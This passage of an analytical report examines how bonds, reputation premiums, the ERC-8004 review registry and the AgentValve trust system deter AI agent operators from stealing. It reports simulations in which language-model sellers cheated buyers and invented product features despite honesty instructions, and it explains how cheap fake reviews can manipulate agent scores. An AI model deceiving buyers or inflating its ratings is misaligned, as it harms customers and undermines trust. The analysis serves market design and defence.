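Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (7 September 2026) argues that the bond should compensate the buyer, because burning it punishes the seller but leaves the buyer no better off. It also argues that buyers will deal with strangers more readily if bad work reliably leads to compensation. To stop buyers from profiting, it would cap the payment at the damage that the evaluator finds. Moonbeam has a stake in the matter because it is building contracts to guarantee agents' work, which it had not yet deployed.

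The cap works for honest buyers but doesn't prevent false claims, because a buyer who lost nothing can still gain the full payment by convincing the evaluator of a loss. The cap could also weaken deterrence. In the running example, the buyer would receive $700 of the $800 bond. If the other $100 went back to the operator, the bond would deter no better than a $700 one, which is too small, so the contract has to burn the $100 or send it to a third party. Moonbeam also plans to block any settlement that contradicts a recomputed verdict, but this suits work that software can check better than it suits a delivery of printers.

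Moonbeam adds that voluntary checking is rare, citing a participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion who counted 12 requests for resolution across 96,475 registered agents. People may well skip optional checks, but many of these agents may also have had no real customers, and so little to dispute.

ERC-8004 leaves out bonds. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion gave two reasons: a simple bond without a way to verify work and settle disputes would provide too little security for most uses, and any single mechanism would suit some agents and exclude others. The contributor suggested separate standards or protocols for particular purposes. AgentChain's 24-hour challenge period, for instance, suits a computation but not supplies that take a week to arrive. Without a common mechanism, buyers must find out for each agent who judges complaints, how long they have to complain and whether they would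 receive any of the bond.

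## Reputation-based pricing and the temptation to cheat

A damaged reputation reduces an operator's future income, whereas a forfeited bond takes money it already has. Buyers who hear of a theft hire somebody else, so nobody has to hold a deposit or rule on a claim, although buyers still have to find out what happened. Losing future work hurts the operator only if that work pays better than its alternatives. Reputation therefore deters theft only when honest operators can charge a price premium, an extra amount that buyers pay for a good record.

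### How much extra honest work has to pay

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, trace the idea to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals. Klein and Leffler asked whether such extra pay could replace courts altogether. In their model nobody enforces contracts, managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and buyers cannot check quality before they pay. If a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next round and stops buying its high-quality goods.

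Even if every buyer hears about a firm's cheating, the firm has no reason to stay honest when its price only covers its costs. Its future sales bring no profit, so it loses nothing when customers leave. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality, so better products disappear from the market even though buyers would have been willing to pay for them.

A higher price can solve the problem. Let m be the margin, meaning what a job pays beyond what the operator could earn elsewhere in the same time. Let r be the rate at which the operator discounts income from one job to the next. A margin that continues indefinitely, starting with the next job, is worth m / r today. If G is the net gain from one theft, honesty pays when

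m / r > G, or m > r × G.

In the supplies job, G is $640, so if r is 1%, the margin must exceed $6.40. An operator who could earn $50 elsewhere has a reason to stay honest for a $60 fee, but one who could earn $55 does not.

The rate r includes interest and any doubt the operator has that the next job will come. With interest alone at 10% a year, an operator with one job a week discounts by about 0.2% per job, and a margin of $1.23 would be enough. If doubt raises r to 5% per job, the margin has to be $32. An operator who knows which job is its last has no future margin to protect. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) describes the consequence for a market that everyone knows will close after 16 rounds. Buyers expect cheating in the last round whatever the seller's record, so the seller has no reason to protect its record in the round before,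 and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The formula also gives buyers a reason to distrust low offers. If an operator that could earn $50 elsewhere offers to do the job for $52, its future margins are worth only $200, far less than it could steal. A buyer's agent that always picks the lowest fee would tend to hire the operators with the least to lose by cheating.

A spending limit reduces the premium that buyers have to pay. In the supplies job, a $100 limit would cut the necessary margin to 40 cents, or 1% of the $40 that the agent could still gain by cheating. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the same formula for sellers who can secretly cut quality, and showed that a minimum quality standard lowers the premium on good products because a cheat can save less. But the standard also removes cheap products that some customers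 want.

### Late discovery and theft on a large scale

Real buyers do not learn of every theft by the next job. If they find out with probability d, the margin in Shapiro's model has to exceed r × G / d. That is $8 if they discover 80% of thefts and $12.80 if they discover half, or 1% of the $800 and $1,280 bonds that the same rates of proof require. Delay is more expensive. If news of a theft takes n jobs to spread, the operator can steal on all of them, and the margin has to exceed

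[(1 + r)^n − 1] × G.

With a delay of five jobs, this comes to about $33, more than half the fee.

A cheat can also take on more work than usual just before its reputation collapses. Raising the price then makes honest future sales more valuable, but it also increases what the cheat collects on each sale. Klein and Leffler found that a high enough price still deters cheating if the cheat's extra output is less than 1 / r times its honest output, where r is the interest rate. At 5%, the limit is 20 times, which few factories could exceed.

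An operator of AI agents could easily exceed this limit by starting more copies. Suppose a translation agent normally does one job at a time and r is 1%, so the limit is 100 times its usual number of jobs. If the operator accepts 200 jobs at once, collects the fees and delivers gibberish, no price would have been high enough to keep it honest. In the supplies job, the thief takes the buyer's money and gives up the fee, so a higher fee does not increase the theft. But the margin needed to deter theft still grows with the number of victims. It would have to be about $69 to deter an operator who normally does one job at a time from stealing on ten. A marketplace can avoid this by capping how many jobs an operator has open at once.

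### Returning under a new name

Klein and Leffler assume that a firm which cheats cannot start again in the same industry under another name, but online it often can. Abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one is called whitewashing, and it shortens the punishment. If a new identity can charge the full premium after ten jobs, a thief loses the margin on only those ten jobs. At 1% discounting, the margin would then have to be about $68 to deter the theft, which is more than the whole fee.

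Gatta and colleagues credit work on "cheap pseudonyms", including Friedman and Resnick's 2001 paper *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, with the insight that reputation is weaker when identities are easy to replace. Honest newcomers bear most of the cost, because buyers cannot tell them from returning thieves. If 5% of new accounts belong to thieves who would take $700, a buyer expects to lose $35 by hiring a newcomer. An honest newcomer would then have to charge $25 to compete with a fully trusted operator who charges $60. If 10% belong to thieves, the expected loss is $70, and buyers would refuse a newcomer even for free.

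*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) models a market in which newcomers have to sell good products at the price of the worst ones until they have proved themselves. Their initial loss equals what a cheat would gain, and the later premium is the return on that loss. For the supplies job, the initial loss would be $640, or nearly 11 jobs without a fee, and the $6.40 margin is 1% of that. A reputation built this way is much like a bond, except that the operator puts up work instead of cash, so an operator with only $300 in the bank could still build one.

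A buyer who gets a bad translation for a low price loses little, but one who gives a newcomer $1,000 to spend can lose $700 even if the newcomer works for free. Newcomers would therefore have to start with jobs that put less of the buyer's money at risk.

A marketplace could help newcomers by guaranteeing their first jobs or promoting them in its listings. But anything that lets a new account earn the premium sooner also makes it cheaper for a thief to return under a new name. The marketplace can avoid this trade-off by identifying each account's operator and banning the operator as well as the account. Gatta and colleagues mention verified payment details and business credentials as ways to identify operators. These checks cost money, and they remove the anonymous entry that some blockchain markets offer.

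A price premium attracts competitors, but if competition pushed the price back down to cost, firms would start cheating. Klein and Leffler conclude that firms compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising. This spending makes it expensive for an established firm to leave the market, so buyers who see it can infer that the firm expects to stay. An operator of agents could send the same signal by paying for an expensive security audit in its own name, but only if it cannot sell the certificate or use it under another name.

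### What a good record earned on eBay

Comparing the prices of reputable and unknown sellers doesn't show what a reputation is worth, since reputable sellers may offer better goods or write better descriptions. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem with the first randomised field experiment on an internet reputation system. An established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names he had created. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used his usual name, by 8.1% of the selling price. A 2003 version of the paper put the difference at 7.6%.

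On a $20 lot, the 8.1% premium is $1.62. If the dealer discounts by 1% per sale, future premiums of that size are worth $162 today, about eight times the $20 he could gain by taking one buyer's money and sending nothing. The premium looks large enough to deter that theft.

The same percentage would not be enough to deter theft in the supplies job. On eBay, a buyer risks roughly the amount that the seller charges, but an operator who handles $1,000 for a $60 fee can steal many times its fee. A premium of 8.1% on the fee is $4.86 a job. Future premiums would be worth $486, which is less than the $640 net gain from theft. An agent that handles other people's money therefore needs a larger premium relative to its fee than one that sells a finished product.

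Buyers also may not pay the premium that deterrence requires. They pay for a good record because it lowers their risk, and Resnick and colleagues judged the eBay premium reasonable given that risk. Suppose unknown operators steal $700 on 1% of jobs and reputable ones never do. A buyer would pay up to $7 extra for a reputable operator, just over the $6.40 needed to deter theft. If unknown operators steal on only 0.5% of jobs, the buyer would pay at most $3.50 extra, and a reputable operator would gain by stealing. So where theft is rare, the premium may be too small to keep it rare unless something else also deters operators.

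A second experiment compared new names with and without bad reviews. One or two bad reviews did not change the prices that new names received, even though these names had few good reviews to offset them. Someone with a new account may therefore have little to lose from cheating once or twice. The evidence comes from one dealer selling postcards to people, so the 8.1% is at best a rough guide to what agents could charge.

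### Reputation in simulated markets

No comparable measurement from a live market of AI agents seems to exist. Erlei and Meub come closest with a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer had a big or a small problem, and only the sellers knew which. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small one. A seller could give the cheap treatment for a big problem, give the expensive one for a small problem, or charge for the expensive one after giving the cheap one. This resembles hiring an expert agent whose advice the buyer cannot check.

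In some of the markets, buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds and avoid those that had treated them badly. Reputation often reduced inadequate treatment and overcharging slightly, but it increased needless treatment and had no consistent effect on the total gains from trade. Buyers focused mainly on how low prices were and hardly considered which prices gave sellers a reason to be honest. Competition drove prices down, and sellers with ordinary or selfish instructions continued to cheat. Klein and Leffler's argument depends on buyers paying extra for honesty, but these buyers mostly favoured low prices.

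The simulation is a hard test for reputation because the game had a known last round, so in theory reputation should have made no difference among selfish players. Each buyer also knew only its own history with a seller, whereas Klein and Leffler's buyers tell each other everything. But when people played the same kind of game in laboratories, the benefits of reputation were more stable. Two other changes worked better with GPT-5.1. In single-round markets, a rule that sellers must solve the buyer's problem brought all buyers into the market. Instructions to value the buyers' welfare nearly ended the cheating.

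Selling agents may also fail to connect their conduct with the sales it loses them. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, competing language-model sellers invented product features at rates of 63–80% despite instructions to be honest. They lied much less when complaints reduced their sales, but only if a short note after each drop in rating reminded them to consider what might have caused the loss. Merely stating the rating rule in the instructions did not produce the same self-correction. An operator who wants an agent to protect its reputation may have to supply such reminders.

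The penalty in that simulation was harsher for sellers with high ratings because the researchers assumed that customers scrutinise a trusted seller less and so complain less often when it misleads them. A given excess of complaints lowered the reputation of a seller with a perfect rating by about 4.6 times as much as that of a seller with a rating near zero. The multiplier depends on how much scrutiny declines, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

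### A good record also gives an operator more to steal

A trusted operator usually gets larger jobs as well as more of them. It therefore has more income to lose from a theft, but also more money within reach. Gatta and colleagues built a model to find out which effect is stronger. It works as follows:

1. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the operator's reputation. The level F is its average rating. The maturity M measures how much recent experience supports the rating.
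2. Together they determine the volume v, the money that customers entrust to the operator in one period. In the simulations, v = √(F × M), so a perfect rating with a maturity of only 0.04 attracts 20% of the maximum volume.
3. An honest operator earns the fee f × v. It also decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings.
4. A dishonest operator takes θ × v, where θ is the share it can steal. It then pays a cost K to re-enter the market and usually starts again with a very low reputation.
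5. The next period begins. The operator values income one period later at β times its present worth, so a discount factor β near 1 means that the future matters a great deal.

In this model, reputation brings the operator more work rather than a higher fee per dollar, but the trade-off resembles Klein and Leffler's. If volume doubles, the fees from honest work and the amount the operator can steal both double. Whether the operator becomes more tempted to steal depends on how the value of all future fees compares with that of a single theft.

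Gatta and colleagues found an exact answer for the limit in which reputation changes extremely slowly. An honest operator then keeps the same volume forever, and its fees are worth f × v / (1 − β). A thief starts again at a small volume v₀ and never grows. With the values below, stealing v₀ would not cover the cost of another re-entry, so the thief works honestly from then on. Theft pays when

θv − K + βfv₀ / (1 − β) > fv / (1 − β).

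Their baseline has θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, K = 0.05 and v₀ = 0.01, on a scale where the maximum volume is 1. If that maximum is $1,000 a period, re-entry costs $50 (K) and a new identity attracts $10 of business (v₀).

| Volume per period | Honest work, β = 0.95 | Theft, β = 0.95 | Honest work, β = 0.90 | Theft, β = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $240 | $101 | $120 | $95 |
| $500 | $600 | $311 | $300 | $305 |
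| $1,000 | $1,200 | $661 | $600 | $655 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, honesty is worth more than theft at every volume, and the gap widens with each extra dollar of business. At 0.90, the operator stays honest while its volume is small, because theft would barely cover the cost of re-entry. Theft is worth more once volume passes $446, or 0.446 of the maximum.

A better reputation makes an operator safer to deal with only if the discount factor β is above the point where f / (1 − β) equals θ, which is about 0.914 for these values. Below that point, a better reputation makes theft more tempting, and the operators with the best records are the most likely to steal.

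An operator with a steady flow of jobs that discounts by 1% per job has a discount factor of about 0.99, which is well within the safe range. Gatta and colleagues relate the discount factor to how often customers arrive. A factor of 0.90 would fit an operator that has infrequent customers or expects to close soon.

The safe result at 0.95 depends on the thief never rebuilding its reputation. Suppose instead that an operator at full volume could steal, pay the $50, earn nothing for 14 periods and then return to full volume. It would give up fees worth about $644 for a gain of $650, so the theft would pay.

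The result also depends on customers noticing every theft. If they notice only half, and an operator who escapes notice keeps its reputation, theft at a discount factor of 0.95 becomes profitable once the volume passes about 0.28. These two changes matter more for an AI agent than the exact fee or re-entry cost, because new identities are cheap and much of the work is hard to check.

### Adding a bond to a reputation

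A bond can close the gap that reputation leaves. Let b be the bond as a share of volume and a the cost per period of tying up each dollar of it. A thief now keeps only θ − b of each dollar it handles, while an honest operator's income falls from f to f − ab. Theft pays when

(θ − b)v − K + β(f − ab)v₀ / (1 − β) > (f − ab)v / (1 − β).

With β = 0.90 and a = 0.02, theft is unprofitable at every volume once b exceeds about 6.9%, so an operator that handles $1,000 would have to deposit $69. The one-off formula, which ignores the operator's future income, gives about 60%, or $602, for the same values. The prospect of future fees therefore provides most of the deterrent, and the bond only has to provide the rest.

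That saving depends on the model's assumption that the operator forfeits its bond and loses its reputation after every theft. If customers can prove only 80% of thefts, and an operator who escapes keeps both its bond and its reputation, the same calculation gives a bond of about 27%. If a marketplace set the bond at 7% because its operators had good reputations, theft could become profitable even if customers failed to prove only a small share of thefts.

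When capital is expensive, a bigger bond can increase the temptation to steal for an operator with a large volume. This happens when a, the cost per period of each dollar of bond, is greater than 1 − β, where β is the discount factor. For example, if β is 0.95 and each dollar of bond costs 7.5 cents a period, a $100 bond costs $7.50 a period. Over the operator's whole future, that is $150 in present value, which is more than the $100 it would lose by stealing.

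Gatta and colleagues proved that, in the slow limit, a bigger bond still never makes stealing the better choice for an operator who is better off honest. The proof requires a to be lower than the fee share f, which keeps honest work profitable. It therefore doesn't cover over-staking, which would begin here if, for instance, capital cost 10% per period and the bond exceeded 60% of volume.

### What the simulations add

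To see what happens when reputation changes faster, Gatta and colleagues solved the full model on a computer. They calculated the operator's best choice at each point on a 300-by-300 grid of possible ratings and maturities. Their main measure was the share of reputations at which theft is the better choice. That share generally fell with larger bonds and with higher discount factors, which they varied from 0.925 to 0.975.

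The formula for the slow limit was accurate when each period changed the rating and maturity by only about 0.1% of the distance to their new values. At that speed, with a discount factor of 0.90 and a capital cost of 3%, a sufficiently large bond eliminated theft at every reputation. The formula puts the required bond at about 8%. As the speed rose to 1%, 10% and 20%, the simulated boundary between honesty and theft moved away from the one the formula predicts. Temptation also no longer moved in one direction as reputation increased, so a marketplace could not assume that the operators with the longest records were either the safest or the riskiest.

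The simulations also compared making a caught thief start again under a new identity with letting it keep its old identity at a lower rating. Starting again generally deterred theft better because the thief lost its whole record. With a 10% weight on the latest rating, a theft by an operator with a perfect, fully mature record would lower its rating from 1 to 0.9 and its volume by only about 5%. A marketplace that averages a theft into hundreds of good reviews punishes it very lightly. Removing the operator's record after a proven theft would work better, although wrongful findings would then hurt honest operators more.

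Gatta and colleagues also examined how hard honest operators work. A better rating reduces effort, because the operator has less room to improve and each further gain brings less extra business. A more mature record increases effort, because a good rating attracts more business when more evidence supports it. Like their finding on bonds and effort, these results cover only operators who never cheat.

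The model leaves out several things that matter in a real market. It replaces chance events with their averages, so an honest operator never suffers from a run of unfair reviews. It follows one identity at a time and ignores fabricated reviews, which would let a thief rebuild its record faster. It uses no data from actual agent markets, so the 0.446 threshold and the 6.9% bond illustrate how the mechanism works and are not recommendations.

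Customers in the model also never consider whether an operator has become too large to trust. Klein and Leffler's buyers do, and they refuse to pay for quality when they know that cheating would be profitable. A marketplace could address this for customers by limiting the volume each operator may handle. In the example with a discount factor of 0.90, a cap of $440 per period would keep theft unprofitable without any bond, as long as customers notice every theft. But no operator could then take the $1,000 supplies job, however good its record.

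## A public reputation registry in use

Reputation deters theft only if the next buyer hears about the theft. A marketplace can keep its own records, but agents that meet on the open internet need records that everyone can read. ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard for registering agents, provides a public place to keep these records. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and a few days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

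### What the registries store

The standard describes three registries, each a smart contract that exists once per blockchain. The Identity Registry gives an agent a number and links that number to a file listing the agent's name, its services and their internet addresses. The number is also a token that its owner can sell. Because reviews are attached to the number, the buyer also gets the agent's record. A thief who paid $300 for a token with a good record would still make a $340 profit on the supplies job.

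The Reputation Registry stores reviews. Each review has a number and up to two tags for what the number measures, such as "uptime". It can also link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment. The reviewer can revoke the review later, but it stays visible, and anyone can reply to it. The contract accepts reviews from anyone except the agent's owner and the accounts that manage the agent.

The Validation Registry would record independent checks, such as the verdict of a validator who re-runs the agent's work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no copy of it in use on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. A guide to *ERC-8004* for Monad, another blockchain, marks it "coming soon". In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, AgentChain's developers report writing a program that would send dispute outcomes to both the Validation and Reputation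 Registries.

The rules for reviewers loosened as the standard developed. In the first draft of *ERC-8004*, from August 2025, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to review it, and the ratings stayed off the blockchain. A later version on Ethereum's standards site put scores from 0 to 100 on the blockchain but still required the agent's signed permission. The contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied require no permission and accept almost any number as a score. An agent can therefore no longer block a client's review by withholding permission, but people can now rate agents they have never dealt with.

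The standard leaves out bonds, payments, penalties for validators and any official score. The text on Ethereum's site says that Sybil identities can inflate an agent's reputation, and that other services are expected to work out which reviewers deserve trust. It also says the registry cannot guarantee that an agent does what its file advertises.

### From reviews to a price

A buyer's software could use the registry as follows:

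1. It chooses which reviewers to count and, if it wants, a single tag.
2. The contract returns the average of the matching reviews that nobody has revoked.
3. The software applies the buyer's own rule, such as hiring only agents that score above 90 or asking them for a smaller bond.

The score could also set a price, with buyers paying more to operators whose scores go with fewer thefts.

An agent's score depends on how the buyer combines its reviews. Sample code in Monad's guide to *ERC-8004* gives the ten most recent reviews a weight of 70% and all older ones 30%. This helps a buyer quickly notice when a good agent gets worse. But ten new reviews of 100 would raise an agent with hundreds of old reviews averaging 20 to a score of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. Ten reviews cost less than three cents, based on the median that Xiong and colleagues measured on Base.

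### Who has registered

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, 173,473 registrations and 155,300 reviews in all.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
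| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Few of these registrations lead to an agent that a buyer could hire. On Ethereum, 53% have no file, and on Base, 37% have none. The paper's abstract describes the 3%, 4% and 15% as having a "live" service, but the analysis counts services declared in the files, some of which may not work. The figures also miss any working agent whose file lacked the standard's exact identifier, because the analysis treated such files as invalid.

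Many registrations came from automated processes. The same description of a trading agent appears in the files of 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. Mass registration can be legitimate. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, perhaps those of its users. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, cite a count of more than 550,000 registered identities by October 2026, but such totals do not reliably show how many agents are active.

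The reviews are also odd. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents (about two-fifths) had no file, so the registry didn't show what they did or how to reach them. Some may have found customers elsewhere, but probably not all of them.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average of reviews must meet before anyone can rely on it:

1. The numbers in the average measure the same thing on the same scale.
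2. A few hostile reviews cannot move the score wherever they like.
3. Each review reflects a real dealing between reviewer and agent that others can verify.
4. Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

The registry met none of them. On Base, 764 reviews had values above 100, and 730 of those recorded revenue. An agent with one rating of 20 and one revenue entry of 1,600 would have an average of 810. Choosing a single tag does not solve this, because people use the same tag differently. Ethereum reviews tagged "review" mix a five-point scale with a hundred-point one. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* recommends recording one star as 20 and five stars as 100. If one catalogue follows this advice and another records the stars as they are, an agent with one star in the first will outrank an agent with five stars in the second.

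Since the contract accepts numbers of up to 38 digits, positive or negative, one review can move any average. If an agent has n reviews averaging m, a single review of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

brings the average to any target τ. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

Limiting reviews to 100 would prevent this but would not stop manipulation. To raise an average to τ would then take

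k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

perfect reviews, rounded up. An agent with ten reviews averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90. Most agents have far fewer reviews than that. On each blockchain, the median agent could reach 90 with a single extra review, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

Hardly any reviewers offered evidence that they had been customers. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of reviews came without a proof of payment or a link to a task. The researchers also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of stablecoin payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the reviews. The check counted payments to anyone, which could overstate the number of customers, but it would miss customers who paid in another way or used a free service.

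A review costs only the blockchain's fee, with a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on Base with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a review. Past earnings only roughly indicate what a manipulator could gain. In the supplies job, the net gain from theft is $640, which would pay for about 237,000 reviews on Base. A hundred perfect reviews there would cost $0.27, plus a small amount to set up the accounts.

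Fake reviews earn $640 only if they persuade a buyer to entrust the agent with $1,000. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone had lost money this way, and median earnings of $0.70 suggest that few buyers trusted these agents with large sums.

### How the study flagged reviewers

A new blockchain account can't pay fees until someone sends it some of the network's own currency. Xiong and colleagues identified the account that first funded each reviewer, then the account that first funded that one, and so on back to a common source. They treated reviewers with the same source as one possible campaign, even when the reviewers were active on different blockchains.

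The test can flag unrelated people. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may all receive their first funds from one of the exchange's accounts, and a company may top up its real customers' accounts as a welcome gift. The researchers excluded smart contracts as sources but mention no such exclusion for exchanges. Some of the 90.6% on Base could therefore be strangers who use the same exchange.

The test can also miss real campaigns if the manipulator funds each account from a different source or sends the money through a smart contract. One operator on Base used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts made no further transactions.

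How much this uncertainty matters depends on the blockchain. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers funded by a single source wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about 74% of all reviews on that chain, and gave a score of 70 nearly three-quarters of the time. A shared exchange would not explain this pattern, so the finding there is convincing even if the test flagged some reviewers wrongly. The evidence on Base relies more on the funding test. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers wrote only 41% of the reviews, and most rated agents still had at least one review after those were removed.

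Flagged reviews did not always raise scores. Among agents that also had other reviews, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. Some of the flagged accounts may belong to automated services that rate agents in bulk. Their scores could be sincere but would still not reflect the experience of independent customers. The flagged Ethereum reviews look more like promotion, because the inflation there was greatest, at a median of 15.9 points, among agents that had a valid file and declared a service, and so could attract customers.

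### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version of the standard:

- Treat an identity as live only if its file loads and follows the required format.
- Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and define one standard tag for an overall rating.
- Replace the plain average with a median or a similar measure, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute.
- Require each review to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least count such reviews separately.
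- Make a review cost more when it has more influence, for example through a stake that a false reviewer forfeits, or give more weight to reviewers who have paid more.
- Group reviewers by source of funds or verified identity, and cap the influence of each group.

They did not test these changes. The first two would remove much of the confusion with little effort, but they would not stop reviewers from lying. A median stops one extreme review from deciding the score, but an agent with ten honest reviews could control its median by adding 11 fake ones, for about three cents on Base. A cap per reviewer would limit the influence of the Base account that reviewed one agent 1,181 times, unless its owner opened more accounts.

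Requiring proof of payment may add little protection against fake reviews. One group of wallets spent 0.02 cents on each circular x402 payment. At that price, backing a fake review with a genuine payment might raise its cost from 0.27 to 0.29 cents. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the reviews that carried proof of payment and the same share of reviews without any evidence.

Giving more weight to larger payments has the same weakness unless the seller loses some of the money, for example to a marketplace commission. At a 5% commission, faking $12,800 of sales would cost $640, as much as the thief gains from one supplies job. The thief could still profit by using the same record to win several jobs at once.

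Grouping reviewers by their source of funds would make manipulation campaigns more expensive, but manipulators could use many sources, and honest reviewers who use the same exchange would have to share a single cap. Requiring verified identities would be harder to evade, but reviewers would lose their anonymity. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* warns that ERC-8004 already creates a permanent public record of who dealt with whom. Requiring payment proofs and verified reviewers would make that record more revealing.

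Independent checks could replace some of the reviews. A related draft on Ethereum's standards site proposes that verifiers examine an agent's web address and wallet, give each a risk score from 0 to 100, and optionally post the results to the Validation Registry. Scales could cause trouble there too, because in the version of ERC-8004 with a 0–100 scale, a validation result of 100 means that the agent passed, while a risk score of 100 presumably means the opposite.

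Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers on the Ethereum team and revised their paper after receiving comments. They do not report the comments or say whether the proposers intend to adopt any of the repairs. Some developers have built their own workarounds. A service called Helixa, for instance, ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base, but this helps only buyers who use Helixa and trust its method.

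### Limiting exposure without a score

Zhang and colleagues take a different approach in AgentValve, a payment system that they published in October 2026. It has no public score to inflate. A smart contract records how much money each agent can risk on particular other agents, and a payment goes through only if a chain of such trust connects the buyer to the seller:

1. The buyer's software searches for one or more chains with enough unused trust to carry the payment. It does this outside the blockchain, where computing is cheap.
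2. The contract checks the proposed chains, transfers the payment and reserves the same amount of trust on every link.
3. If the buyer is satisfied, the contract frees the reserved trust and adds the value of the payment to the buyer's direct trust in the seller.
4. If the buyer complains, the contract deletes the reserved trust. If the buyer does nothing before a deadline, the contract frees the trust and adds none.

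Suppose that A and C are honest and B is a thief. Only two links lead from the honest agents to B's accounts, and each can carry $10. Removing both would disconnect the honest agents from B, so together the links form a cut, with a capacity of $20. B can open four more accounts and record $1,000 of trust between them, but any payment from A or C must still pass through one of the two links. Once A has paid $10 to one of B's accounts and C has paid $10 to another, the contract blocks further payments to any of B's accounts. If A and C complain, the trust is gone, and B cannot get it back by opening another account.

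More generally, let F be the most that honest agents can lose to dishonest ones at a given moment, and let C be the total trust, reserved or not, on links from the honest to the dishonest. Zhang and colleagues prove that

F ≤ C,

however many identities the dishonest agents create. The system needs no evaluator, because a complaint takes no money from the seller and uses up trust on the buyer's own route.

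The cut can grow if a thief behaves well for a while. If A and C are satisfied with their two $10 purchases, the contract adds $10 of trust for each, and the capacity rises to $40. If B works honestly and A and C use the full capacity in every round, the capacity reaches $1,280 after six rounds and $1,260 of purchases. B could then take on the supplies job and steal $700. As in the Gatta model, a good record lets the operator steal more, but here B has to earn the record from honest buyers and cannot fabricate it for 27 cents.

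The limit also caps only what can be lost at any one time. If A does not notice a theft before the deadline, the contract frees the trust, and B can steal the same $10 again. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice a theft, but it ties up trust that other payments need. A malicious buyer can keep trust tied up by repeatedly reserving a route and letting the deadline pass.

Malicious buyers can also complain about good work to destroy trust between honest agents. They must first link themselves to the honest part of the network by paying honest sellers. If a chain can have at most H links, the trust they destroy is at most H − 1 times what they have paid those sellers. With a limit of ten links, that is up to $9 of trust for each dollar paid. They don't necessarily lose the dollar, since they may have received something useful for it or got a refund.

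### Where the trust comes from

In AgentValve, trust starts with a set of accounts called TrustRoots, which the proofs assume are all honest. A new seller can buy trust from a TrustRoot by paying a nonrefundable fee equal to the amount of trust. A thief who paid $1,000 for $1,000 of trust and immediately stole $700 would lose money. An honest newcomer would need the fees from 17 supplies jobs to recover the same $1,000, so most would probably buy a little trust and build on it with small jobs.

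A TrustRoot also vouches for sellers when a new buyer makes its first payment, before the buyer has built any trust of its own. A dishonest or careless TrustRoot could direct new buyers to thieves. Anyone can join AgentValve without permission, but its users depend on whoever chose the TrustRoots, much as customers of an ordinary marketplace depend on the company that runs it.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on an artificial network and on one they built from Ethereum transactions between 29 January and 2 August 2026. The second network had 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, and they inferred the amount of trust from past payments. They added up to 10,000 fake identities to parts of each network. Possible losses stayed within the cut, whereas two simple rules based on everyone's positive feedback allowed losses 10,000 times as large. The first result confirms that the prototype follows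 the proof. The comparison is less informative because neither rule filters out fake reviewers.

More seriously, the system also blocks honest payments. In the network based on Ethereum, the median link could carry about $12. In a test of 100 payments of that size or smaller, only 50 went through, even with chains of up to ten links and up to eight chains per payment. Another 44 were impossible under any settings, because there was too little trust between buyer and seller. In a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, nearly all payments went through with the same settings. AgentValve would therefore work best in a market that already had many satisfied customers. A $1,000 supplies job is far more than the links in the Ethereum network could usually carry.

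A payment over a single link costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, roughly three times as much as an ordinary token transfer, and feedback costs extra. To save storage, the contract keeps only a cryptographic fingerprint of the route, which lowered the cost of complicated payments by up to 41%. A payment split across eight separate chains of eight links would still cost $0.67 to $3.36. The operator in the supplies job could pay that out of a $60 fee, but even a single-link payment at its cheapest costs four times as much as a one-cent weather report.

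## How insurers price an agent's mistakes
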